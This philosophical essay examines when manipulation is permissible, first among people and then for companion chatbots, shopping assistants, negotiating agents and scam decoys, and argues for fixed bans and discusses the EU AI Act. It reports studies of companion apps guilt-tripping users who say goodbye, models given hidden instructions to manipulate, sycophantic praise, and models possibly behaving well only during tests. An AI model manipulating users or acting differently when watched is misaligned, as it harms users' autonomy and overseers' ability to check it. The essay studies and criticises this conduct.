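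Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, answers that research ethics should not sink to the "ethics" of the marketplace. He estimates that about 30% of people refuse to take part in research, and he worries when researchers report few refusals or none. He seems right about the daily-life standard, because adults are on their guard against ordinary advertising, but patients don't expect a sales pitch from a hospital. The timing of such a technique also matters, though. If it only gets a woman to ring for details, she can still hear about the risks and say no. The same sentence on the consent form could influence the decision itself.

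### Lawyers and their opponents

Lawyers owe their clients much of what doctors owe their patients, but they may treat opponents in ways that would be wrong for most of us. Suppose Tonya is suing Irving over an injury, and her lawyer thinks Tonya should accept a $30,000 settlement. The lawyer may let Irving believe that Tonya is looking forward to a trial, but she may not frighten Tonya into settling by exaggerating how bad cross-examination would be, especially if she does it to collect her fee sooner.

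Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, doubts that roles can create permissions like the lawyer's permission to mislead Irving. He imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and manipulate each other for their own gain. People in neighbouring Roland do exactly the same things, but each acts as somebody else's faithful agent and is proud of doing his duty. The victims are no better off in Roland. The agents can't excuse themselves by saying that they promised, because a promise to wrong somebody, such as a contract killer's, has no moral force. Renaming what they do doesn't help either, since a lie is still a lie if lawyers call it zealous advocacy.

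This suggests why a role can tighten duties more easily than it can loosen them. When the lawyer takes the case, Tonya gains new claims against her. But their agreement can't take away any claim Irving has, because he wasn't a party to it.

Applbaum doesn't conclude that every sharp tactic is wrong. He thinks the most promising defence is fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share. If Irving willingly benefits from a system in which each lawyer presses her own client's case, he can't fairly object when Tonya's lawyer does so. This defence depends on how much Irving benefits from the system, so it is much weaker if he can't afford a lawyer.

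Fair play is also a poor defence when the person who suffers is a witness. Suppose a defence lawyer knows that a robbery victim is telling the truth, but questions her about trivial gaps in her memory to make the jury doubt her. The victim didn't choose to take part in the contest. If the lawyer is justified, it is because innocent defendants need lawyers who test the evidence as hard as they can, and that benefit outweighs what the lawyer does to the victim and the jury.

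We would then expect some moral residue, and the defence lawyer Abbe Smith seems to acknowledge it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Canceling Lawyers and Role Morality* quotes her as saying that victims of serious crime "get to hate us". But Applbaum warns that an action can be wrong to do even if it isn't wrong to allow. Judges may have to permit such questions because they can't tell what a lawyer privately knows, but she may still be wrong to ask them.

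### Nudges and unavoidable influence

Governments sometimes steer people with what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, subtle influences meant to help them make better choices without coercing them. A government might make everyone an organ donor unless they opt out, or plant trees closer together near a sharp bend so that drivers slow down.

Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival and death rates has to say one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a packed train but still may not bump his rival out of the door.

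The example shows that unavoidability doesn't justify every deliberate influence, but not that deliberate influence is always worse than accidental influence. Jones would do nothing wrong if he deliberately leaned away from a man with a broken arm and so bumped somebody else. A cafeteria manager who tossed a coin to decide what went at eye level would show her customers no more respect than one who chose fruit. A manager has to put something there, and her customers' health is a better reason for the choice than a payment from a chocolate company. But this defends only unavoidable influences, such as the default on a donor form, and not optional ones, such as a photograph of a dying child on the same form.

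Because officials act in the public's name, they should also be open about how they influence people. Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity principle, under which a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Noggle (2021) gives a reason for something like this principle in *Manipulation in Politics*, where he says that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Citizens who learn that a ministry manipulated them into eating less salt can still vote the government out, but they may never realise that they should if it manipulates their beliefs about the government itself.

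Wilkinson has pointed out a weakness of the principle: some governments seem comfortable defending very manipulative policies. It would be safer to require governments to announce what they are doing, as Singapore's does when it writes to people to tell them that they are organ donors by default. The trees near the bend would meet this requirement, since drivers can read about them in the newspaper and still slow down, but a made-up story about a fatal crash there would stop working as soon as the government admitted that it was false.

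### Should companies get more freedom than governments?

Dowding and Oprea apply their symmetry criterion to public and private nudges. If we worry when a government cafeteria puts salad at eye level, we should also worry when a private one puts its most profitable cakes there.

Mark White disagrees. He thinks manipulation by companies is less bad than manipulation by governments because customers can go elsewhere, because companies don't claim to know what is good for us, and because we expect it and are on our guard. Dowding and Oprea reply that customers can leave only if they notice the manipulation and some other company doesn't use it. They also see no reason why steering people toward what is good for them should be worse than steering them at their expense. As for being on our guard, they say surveys don't suggest people trust governments more than businesses, and that a tactic doesn't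 stop being manipulative because people have learned to resist it.

These are good replies, but the same standards can still lead to different verdicts on governments and companies. One standard is whether people can leave. They can usually avoid a coffee shop they dislike, but not the tax office. Another is who benefits, and government nudges often do better than companies' nudges on this standard. A private firm that runs the only hospital in a region is more like the tax office than the coffee shop, so it should have nearly the same duties as a government. The remaining difference is that a government acts in its citizens' name.

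Dowding and Oprea also suggest that a manipulative nudge may be acceptable in a country where the average citizen cares more about welfare than autonomy, which they think is more likely in Sweden than in the United States. Knowing what the average citizen prefers might help a government choose its policies, but the average citizen can't waive other people's claims against being manipulated. A Swede who hates being steered has as good a complaint as an American who does. An easy way to opt out would at least weaken that complaint.

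### Experts who leave out misleading facts

Suppose that 950,000 of a city's one million people have been vaccinated against a virus. One week, the hospitals admit 60 vaccinated and 40 unvaccinated people who have caught it. That is about 6 out of every 100,000 vaccinated people, compared with 80 out of every 100,000 unvaccinated people. But 60% of the patients were vaccinated, and many people would conclude from that figure that the vaccine doesn't work. The health department, which is running a vaccination campaign, decides not to mention the figure because it would mislead people.

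Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. In his example, Anna keeps facts from Bob because she expects them to mislead him. It counts as rational manipulation only if the audience has no compelling reason to expect it, so a lawyer's one-sided case in court usually doesn't count. By contrast, people listen to a health department partly because they think it is telling them everything that matters.

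Breakey argues that the department treats people in a way they haven't agreed to, fails to respect their ability to weigh evidence, and takes over a judgment they are entitled to make for themselves. The department also leaves them with a fragile belief. Someone who later sees the 60% figure on a friend's phone won't know how to answer it, and she will have a new reason to distrust the department.

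The philosopher Stephen John has defended some concealment by climate scientists. He argues that most people have an idealised picture of how scientists work, so if they learn about normal practices, such as leaving out some data sets, they may doubt that the planet is warming. Breakey replies that the special duties of a profession such as law are public knowledge, whereas John asks scientists to suppress true facts secretly.

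John's worry is reasonable, since some people will remember the 60% and forget the explanation. But hospital figures usually come out anyway, and a department that stays silent leaves it to others to explain them. The department would do better to publish the figure with the two rates.

Breakey doesn't expect experts to mention everything. They may put what they consider the best evidence first, and they may run out of time. A 20-second radio announcement can leave out the 60% figure, but an official who takes questions for an hour and keeps avoiding it is hiding it. Breakey also allows that the consequences might justify withholding a fact in rare, urgent cases where a great deal is at stake.

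Doctors' duties are less clear, because patients expect them to focus on the science but also to mention whatever the patient would find relevant. Suppose the last patient Tonya's surgeon operated on died of an unrelated infection. He probably doesn't need to mention this, since it has almost no bearing on her own risk, but he should tell her if she asks how his last patient did.

Governments have less excuse for withholding such facts because they can usually publish an explanation and correct misunderstandings later. Breakey also warns that a system for suppressing false claims can expand to suppress true but misleading ones, and then true ones that are politically unwelcome. The officials who decide what would mislead the public may be the ones the facts would embarrass.

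## Whether permissions for people carry over to AI systems

A friend may use some tactics that a doctor may not, and people now turn to AI systems in both roles. People also ask AI systems what to buy and use them to bargain. Every excuse for manipulation between people depends on some fact, such as that both players chose the game or that the target is committing a crime. An AI system has the same permission only if that fact, or another with the same moral significance, holds in its case too.

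Suppose Tonya talks most evenings to a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend or romantic partner. She uses an online store's shopping assistant to find a coat. An AI agent bargains for her when she buys Irving's old car, and her phone company runs a decoy that keeps scammers talking.

### Systems without intentions

Philosophers dispute whether AI systems manipulate anyone. Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out that algorithms don't seem to have intentions and that the people who build them may not intend to manipulate. One response is to require only carelessness about the target's reasons, as Klenk does in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the target instead, and argues that Othello's jealousy would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out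 to be a cyborg.

We can assign moral responsibility without settling whether chatbots can manipulate. Suppose a company finds that customers stay longer when its chatbot begs them not to go, and it releases the chatbot anyway. If chatbots can manipulate, the company has knowingly exposed its customers to a manipulator, and if they can't, it has chosen to use the chatbot as a tool, like a misleading web page. A company that never checked what its chatbot does to people is at least careless. So when we say that a chatbot may not do something, we can mean that its maker may not build it to do that or knowingly let it continue.

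### Courtship with a companion

Harvard University's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) cites work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reporting that about half the users of the companion app Replika have romantic relationships with their chatbots.

Tonya can agree to some pretence. If she has set up her companion as a moody poet who plays hard to get, its feigned indifference is part of a story she chose, and she can't complain about it any more than a theatregoer can complain that the actors aren't really in love. But people can take part in a deception without consenting to it. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) discuss how users become involved in their own deception by chatbots, and see this as a reason to look for ways to protect users.

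Courtship also permits less pretence from a chatbot than from a person. A man who feigns indifference risks losing Tonya, and she will soon find out how keen he is. The chatbot risks nothing, and she will never discover a person behind its messages. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that relationships with chatbots lack the mutual understanding that people can have and that they depend on commercial platforms. Some users have grieved after a software update changed their companion. Courtship can therefore excuse pretence within the story, but it cannot excuse influencing Tonya's real decisions, such as how much to pay or when to go to bed.

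### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied one of these real decisions, whether to stop talking. They had a language model play a user on six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently do without such tactics.

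The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye to it. Each person was randomly given one of six replies and could leave at any time.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
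| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Is surprised that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The "one more thing" reply made people curious, and several of the others made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

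These results show that the replies change what people do, but not that they wrong anyone, since a friend who remembers one more thing at the door may keep you just as long. The friend usually has something to say, though, whereas the app can send the same line when there is nothing to add. The plea, which we would call emotional blackmail if a person said it, is worse because it asks for sympathy with a need that, as far as anyone can tell, the chatbot doesn't have.

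The loss in the experiment was also small, about 80 extra seconds for paid participants who had just met the chatbot. A lonely user who hears such pleas every night for a year might lose much more. De Freitas and colleagues leave long-term use and the effects on adolescents to later research. They also don't know whether developers asked for these replies or training produced them. The answer would affect how much we should blame the developers, but they should remove the replies either way.

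### Care and the user's own good

Parents may trick a two-year-old into taking medicine because they have a duty of care and he can't yet look after himself. Tonya is an adult, and nobody has put any of the four systems in charge of her. If her daughter uses a companion, Tonya keeps her parental authority and doesn't hand it to a software company by installing an app.

The target's own benefit is a more promising justification for manipulation by an AI system. Suppose Tonya tells her companion chatbot at two in the morning that she is going back to the partner who beat her. A friend might be justified in using a mild guilt trip to stop her. The chatbot's case is weaker because it can try every honest approach a friend could, and it can keep talking without getting tired. It also knows only what she has typed, so it is more likely than a friend to misjudge the danger.

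*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes whether an AI system's influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong, which it argues depends partly on whether the influence benefits the user or serves a competing incentive. It also warns that steering someone away from a considered choice can be good for the population but paternalistic toward that person. Benefit alone therefore doesn't justify manipulation, which must also be necessary. A large experiment gives some evidence on whether it is.

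*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, or chose between two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The other gave only the goal and a rule against deceiving anyone.

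In the policy chats, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds about policy, and both did better than the cards. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing preferences but no better at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

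If an AI persuades people equally well without being told to manipulate them, manipulation is unnecessary and a good outcome can't justify it. The policy results suggest that the AI does, but the supplement results don't. Even without those instructions, the AI hid its goal and sometimes used manipulative tactics, so nobody has yet compared manipulation with open, honest persuasion. The studies also can't establish whether manipulation is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues assume that it is pro tanto harmful because it doesn't respect people's ability to deliberate. Some of their participants may also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

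### Bargaining and forfeiture

An AI agent that negotiates for someone has the best claim to a permission that people have. Suppose Tonya would pay up to $9,000 for Irving's car, and her AI agent tells him that she can't go above $8,000. If Irving knows that he is dealing with a buyer's agent and that such agents bluff, he has no more reason to complain than if Tonya had bluffed him herself. The agent still may not invent another seller, because Tonya may not either.

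The permission to bluff is less secure for the agent, for two reasons. First, people may expect software to state facts, so the agent should make clear what it is and whose side it is on. Second, the agent may have bargained over thousands of cars, while Irving has sold two. A convention that lets both sides bluff is fair only if both can use it, and Irving may soon need his own agent to do so.

The agent's permission to bluff applies only to Irving. It doesn't extend to Tonya, because she never agreed to bargain with her own agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises concerns about people who use their agents to manipulate others, and also about advertisers and platform operators who influence agents through default settings and commercial incentives. For example, a car-finance company earns more from a bigger loan, so if it pays for the agent, the agent may tell Tonya that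 $8,800 is the best price she will get.

The shopping assistant could bargain for the store if it openly haggled over the price of the coat. But Tonya asked it what to buy, and it answers as an adviser. If it shows her $900 coats first so that $300 will seem cheap, she has the same complaint that a shopper would have against a saleswoman whose advice she relied on.

Forfeiture carries over to the scam decoy almost unchanged, since a fraudster loses his claim to an honest conversation by attempting fraud, whether a person or an AI answers the phone. The limits carry over too, so the decoy should waste his time but not terrify him. A company that runs decoys has to plan for mistakes. If one call in 200 comes from an innocent person, a hobbyist who takes 200 calls a year will bother one of them, but a phone company that takes two million will bother 10,000. The decoy therefore needs a quick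 way to let a caller through.

The other three systems will rarely need this justification. For example, if a user asks her AI companion to help her cheat an insurer, it can simply refuse.

| Ground | Companion chatbot | Shopping assistant | Negotiating agent | Scam decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual courtship | Only within a story the user chose | No | No | No |
| Parental care | No | No | No | No |
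| Bargaining conventions | No | Only if it openly haggles for the store | Yes, toward the other side | No |
| Forfeiture | Hardly ever, since it can refuse | Hardly ever, since it can refuse the sale | Only to stop a fraud by the other side | Yes, with mild tactics |
| The target's benefit | Only in an emergency with no honest alternative | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Not for scammers |

### What may break the transfer

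Even when a justification for manipulation seems to apply, AI systems differ from people in ways that can weaken it, most obviously in scale. Irving guilt-tripped one woman based on his own judgment, whereas a company that lets its chatbot do the same adopts a policy. Suppose the chatbot manipulates 100,000 users a year into staying away from partners it classifies as dangerous, and that 95% of these classifications are correct. Each year it would protect 95,000 people and manipulate 5,000 others out of safe relationships.

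These numbers don't show that the policy is wrong, because 100,000 equally accurate friends would make as many mistakes. But each friend could honestly say that he had no reason to expect a mistake in his case, and the company can't. Friends also want different things for us, so their mistakes partly cancel out, while a single system can push everybody in the same direction.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above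 five and for strictness if it was below five.

Forty-seven people returned for a follow-up about two weeks later. Their average rating of the acts the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also discussed acts they had rated low, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The average barely changed after the neutral chats.

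The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the neutral chats are a poor check on it because their average rating started near the middle. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that they didn't notice the influence, but asking them would have been a better test.

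People often change their minds about nepotism because they have heard a good point, which does not wrong them. But the participants could complain about the hidden instruction. If a company gave the same instruction to a chatbot with 100 million users, a change of half a point might alter what a whole society tolerates, even if no single user lost much. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that uses personal data to influence behaviour. They think objections based on manipulation are stronger when they concern social structures than when they concern a system's interactions with one user.

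Detailed knowledge of the target is another difference. Tonya's companion may have a record of her divorce, her debts and the time of night when she feels worst, while she has no comparable information about the company. A compliment that is harmless from a stranger is more manipulative if software chose it because it works on people whose partners have just left them. Still, the effect of such knowledge is easy to exaggerate. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting research on personalised messages. One study found them significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* argues against the popular claim that users have little or no control over automated influence, drawing partly on evidence about targeted advertising.

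Friends are also vulnerable to each other. If Irving tricks Tonya and she finds out, he has to face her anger and may lose her friendship. That gives him a reason to be careful and gives her some power over him. A chatbot that tricks her has nothing to lose, and its designers will probably never hear her complaints.

Customers can punish a company by leaving, but only if they notice what it is doing. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies to a goodbye from an imaginary company's app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply and 70 for the plea not to leave. It was 43 for "one more thing", so the reply that had kept people longest made them no more likely than a neutral one to say they would stop using the app. Noticing does seem to help. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, describing the same research,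 reports that people were less likely to stay out of curiosity when they saw the reply as manipulative.

The most serious difference is that a company often makes money from an AI system's influence. Companion apps earn from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when users stay longer. If Irving is in love with Tonya, we have good reason to distrust his judgment about what she needs. We have at least as much reason to distrust a company's judgment that she needs another half hour of chat. A company can limit what its chatbot remembers and set up a proper complaints office, but neither will help much if the company still earns more whenever the chatbot talks a user out of leaving.

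### Does an assistant owe its user loyalty?

If the trouble is whom the system works for, one remedy is to make it work for the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods are fiduciaries, like trustees. These developers control things that matter greatly to users' welfare, and users come to rely on them without being able to check what they are doing. Lange thinks a fiduciary must also have undertaken to act in the other person's interest, since employers have a great deal of control over their employees without being their fiduciaries. He thinks developers do this by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user.

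The duty of loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaches her duty even if the business does well, because her conflict of interest compromised the decision. Lange argues that a developer can likewise breach its duty without harming anyone. This explains why Tonya would have grounds to object to the "one more thing" reply even if she lost only a minute and didn't mind.

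For Lange, training an assistant on signs that users have really benefited creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, and relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows they mislead and keeps them because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. Measures tied to keeping customers or making money from them are a conflict of interest from the start. The developer has to remove the conflict or keep it from affecting design, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves. If it can do neither, it has to stop the activity.

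The idea of an undertaking fits the negotiating agent best, since Tonya asked it to act for her. It also fits a companion that presents itself as devoted to her, but it fits the store's assistant only if that assistant poses as her adviser and not as a salesperson. The decoy has undertaken nothing toward the scammer.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also wants conversational AI to meet a fiduciary standard, and notes that the law doesn't currently impose one. He answers the objection that a tool can't owe loyalty by saying that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. He would require a chatbot that advises on business loans to disclose any money its owner has received from payday lenders. That is a sensible minimum, but disclosure didn't stop gambling companies from exploiting people who knew what free bets were for.

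The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have raised broader objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. As Lange summarises them, the conflict of interest is built into the business, the duty would be hard to enforce at that scale, and the label might hinder stronger measures. He replies that his proposal covers only long-term assistants, not platforms in general, and that it should add to regulation instead of replacing it. This answers the objection about stronger measures better than the one about conflicts of interest. If a companion app depends on engagement, separating two teams may not change much, and Lange accepts that some companies might have to give up the practice.

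Loyalty also doesn't rule out all manipulation. A perfectly loyal assistant might trick Tonya for her own good, as a devoted friend might. To prevent that, the assistant must owe her honesty as well as loyalty.

### What a good friend may do

Broad definitions of manipulation include some acts of kindness. Suppose Tonya is nervous the night before a job interview. Her AI companion mentions that she has prepared for three weeks, asks about the project she is proudest of, and doesn't bring up her last rejection. It chooses every word for its effect on her mood. If this is manipulation, a ban on manipulation would forbid an AI system from doing what any good friend would do, and Tonya would go to the interview worse prepared.

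The benefits of such conversations may be large. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* notes that advocates hope companions will reduce loneliness and improve mental health. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companions did make people less lonely, apparently because users felt heard. A chatbot that answered every sad message with a list of considerations would probably not have this effect. Erickson warns against an assistant so protective that it won't tell an adult about vaping.

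These are good reasons to let AI systems be tactful and warm, but they don't support much deception. Everything the companion told Tonya was true and relevant to how she should feel about the interview. It would be different if she showed it a weak business plan and it called the plan brilliant. A friend might do that once, and her other friends would probably correct him. Chatbots generally tend to agree with users because, as Lange explains, human raters reward agreement during training. The same false praise could therefore encourage many thousands of people to put their savings into bad plans.

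A harder case is a woman with dementia who asks her care home's companion chatbot when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming. The chatbot can ask her to tell it about him, which is honest and may comfort her. But if she is frantic and only "He'll be here later" would calm her, the chatbot has as good a reason to say it as a nurse would. Unlike the nurse, though, the chatbot doesn't know that she has dementia and isn't a confused new widow who needs the truth. Her family and the staff could tell it so and decide in advance what it should say to her, and they would then be the ones responsible for the lie.

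## Fixed bans on manipulation by AI systems

A company whose chatbot talks to millions of strangers can't decide in advance what it should tell each of them, as a care home can for one woman with dementia. The company has to either let the system judge when manipulation is justified or give it a bright-line ban, which forbids manipulation without weighing each case.

One can support a fixed ban on manipulation by AI systems without believing that manipulation is always wrong. Similarly, a judge may not hear her own brother's case, even though some judges would be fair. The rule makes no exception for fair judges because a judge can't easily tell whether she is one, nobody else can check, and the public would distrust her verdict even if it was right.

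Whether an act is wrong is a different question from what rule people should follow about it. Someone who thinks manipulation is only pro tanto wrong may still want AI systems never to do it. Someone who thinks manipulation is morally neutral may want the same rule if the harmful kind is common and hard to tell from the harmless kind. Someone who thinks manipulation is justified once the stakes are high enough may want it too, since a system may be unable to tell whether they are.

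### Sunstein's norm and his proposed right

In defending a norm against manipulation, Sunstein imagines a manipulator who cares only about the people he manipulates, knows everything he needs to about them and never makes a mistake. If welfare is all that matters, we should celebrate this person, and nothing about manipulation itself would justify banning it.

Real manipulators are rarely both informed and kind. They often have aims of their own, and they usually know less than the target does about her situation, tastes and values. Sunstein asks why someone who cared about her wouldn't try to persuade her instead. There are sometimes good reasons, such as when time is short or she is a small child, but they are unusual. He concludes that the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is both informed and kind.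 He also separates the question of whether manipulation raises welfare from whether a regulator should ban it. The second question depends on how competent the regulator is, what it costs to decide cases, and how differently people react to the same message.

AI systems may come closer to this ideal manipulator's knowledge as they improve. A companion chatbot that has talked to Tonya every evening for three years may have information about her that Irving doesn't. But greater ability doesn't change whose interests a system serves. A system that has detailed information about her and earns money from her loneliness is further from the ideal than one with no information about her.

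Sunstein has since gone beyond a rule of thumb. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he argues that Kantians should accept a moral right not to be manipulated because manipulation insults people's dignity, and that welfarists should accept it because manipulators usually know too little. He is more cautious about a legal right. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he recommends starting with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He regards these as a form of theft.

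A right is stronger than a rule of thumb because someone whose right you infringe has grounds to complain even if you meant well. A welfarist can accept this if people do better overall when everyone treats the right as firm.

### A million conversations

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 conversations, and manipulation is justified in 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the system judges correctly 99% of the time, both when manipulation is justified and when it isn't. It rightly manipulates people in 990 conversations, but it also wrongly manipulates people in 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. About ten in every eleven of its manipulations are therefore unjustified.

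Even such an accurate system produces this result because justified cases are so rare. Medical screening has the same problem, since even a good test for a rare disease mostly flags healthy people.

| How often the system judges correctly | People it rightly manipulates | People it wrongly manipulates | Wrong cases for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 53 |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |
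| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The last column also gives the ratio of good to harm at which the verdict changes. At 99% accuracy, letting the system judge does more good than harm only if each justified manipulation does about ten times as much good as each wrongful one does harm. That could easily be true. Suppose a justified manipulation does 100 units of good by keeping someone out of serious danger, and a wrongful one does 5 units of harm by causing its target needless guilt and a wasted evening. The system then does 99,000 units of good and 49,950 of harm, so a ban would leave people worse off.

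But under a ban, the system can still help the people in danger by talking to them honestly. If honesty would have kept 60% of them safe, manipulation adds only 40 units per person on average, or 39,600 in all, which is less than the harm. The case for a ban therefore depends on how well honesty works and how often the system is wrong. Honest persuasion by AI may work quite well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments on influence. In the Google DeepMind studies, the model was about as persuasive on policy without instructions to manipulate as with them.

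A defender of judgment could answer that the system should manipulate only when it is nearly certain. It might then help only 500 of the 1,000 people in danger, but wrongly manipulate just one in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 people. Even at 40 units of good for each person helped, that is 20,000 units of good and 500 of harm, which is much better than a ban.

This is a good argument if the figures are right, but that would be hard to show. To measure an error rate of one in 10,000, researchers need tens of thousands of conversations in which they know what the person really needed. They seldom know this for even one conversation, since a user who stops replying may be safe or in hospital.

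### Why the errors may be worse than they look

The calculation also treats the system's errors as random, and they probably aren't. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* mentions two ways a system can become manipulative without anyone intending it. Its training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or it may learn that manipulative replies get good ratings from the people who judge them. A system trained in either way is likely to find manipulation justified too often, especially where manipulation pleases users or keeps them talking. If its error rate is 3% instead of 1% in half of the 999,000 conversations, because the company profits from longer chats there, the number of people it wrongly manipulates doubles to 19,980.

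People would also learn to exploit any exceptions to a ban. If the system may help to manipulate someone who is in danger, a jealous man can tell it that his girlfriend is suicidal and ask for a message that will keep her at home. A company that sells diet plans can instruct its chatbot that customers who cancel tend to make themselves ill. People tell such stories to their friends too, and some friends may not believe them, but a story that fools a model will often work on every copy of it. A ban without exceptions makes the man's story useless, though he can still try to pass the message off as something other than manipulation.

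It is also easier to check whether a system obeys a ban than whether it obeys a rule with exceptions. Every manipulative reply to a goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues recorded from companion apps would violate a ban. If the rule allowed manipulation for the user's own good, a tester would have to work out for each reply whether a real user might have been in danger, and the company could always say that the user had seemed to be. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system could obey the ban only during tests. Testers therefore also need some access to real conversations.

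Finally, a ban affects how people interpret everything else the system tells them. If Tonya knows that her companion never manipulates her, she can believe it when it says "this plan worries me." If it does so whenever it thinks she needs it, she has to wonder each time whether it is manipulating her. That doubt extends to all million conversations, including the 999,000 in which nobody was in danger. The company can't avoid this by keeping the exceptions secret, because users who discovered them would have even less reason to trust the system.

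### What the European Union forbids

The best-known legal ban on manipulation by AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A law firm's marked-up text, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current wording. Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions:

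- The techniques must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They must lead someone to a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision must cause significant harm to her or to other people, or be reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too applies only to material distortion that is likely to cause significant harm.

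The European Commission thinks authorities should read these bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a violation doesn't require proof that the company meant to manipulate anyone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy Under the EU AI Act*, a therapy chatbot that pushes young people into harming themselves could be illegal even if its maker did not intend this. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour, provided the company has taken appropriate precautions.

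Nobody can defend a system that meets all the conditions in Article 5 by pointing to its benefits. But the ban is less absolute than it looks, because an authority can weigh benefits against harms when deciding whether the harm is significant. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They may feel discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers these "outweighed by the long-term benefits" and concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require the smokers' consent, although it does require consent for subliminal techniques in psychological treatment. This should trouble anyone who thinks people have a right not to be manipulated, since the company could ask the smokers for their consent.

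The harm condition also excludes most everyday manipulation. A companion app breaks the law if it makes users so dependent that some are likely to suffer serious psychological harm. But the Commission accepts a companion that uses humanlike design to keep people engaged, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A "one more thing" reply that keeps someone talking for 80 seconds would hardly count as causing significant harm, unless such replies added up to something much worse over months.

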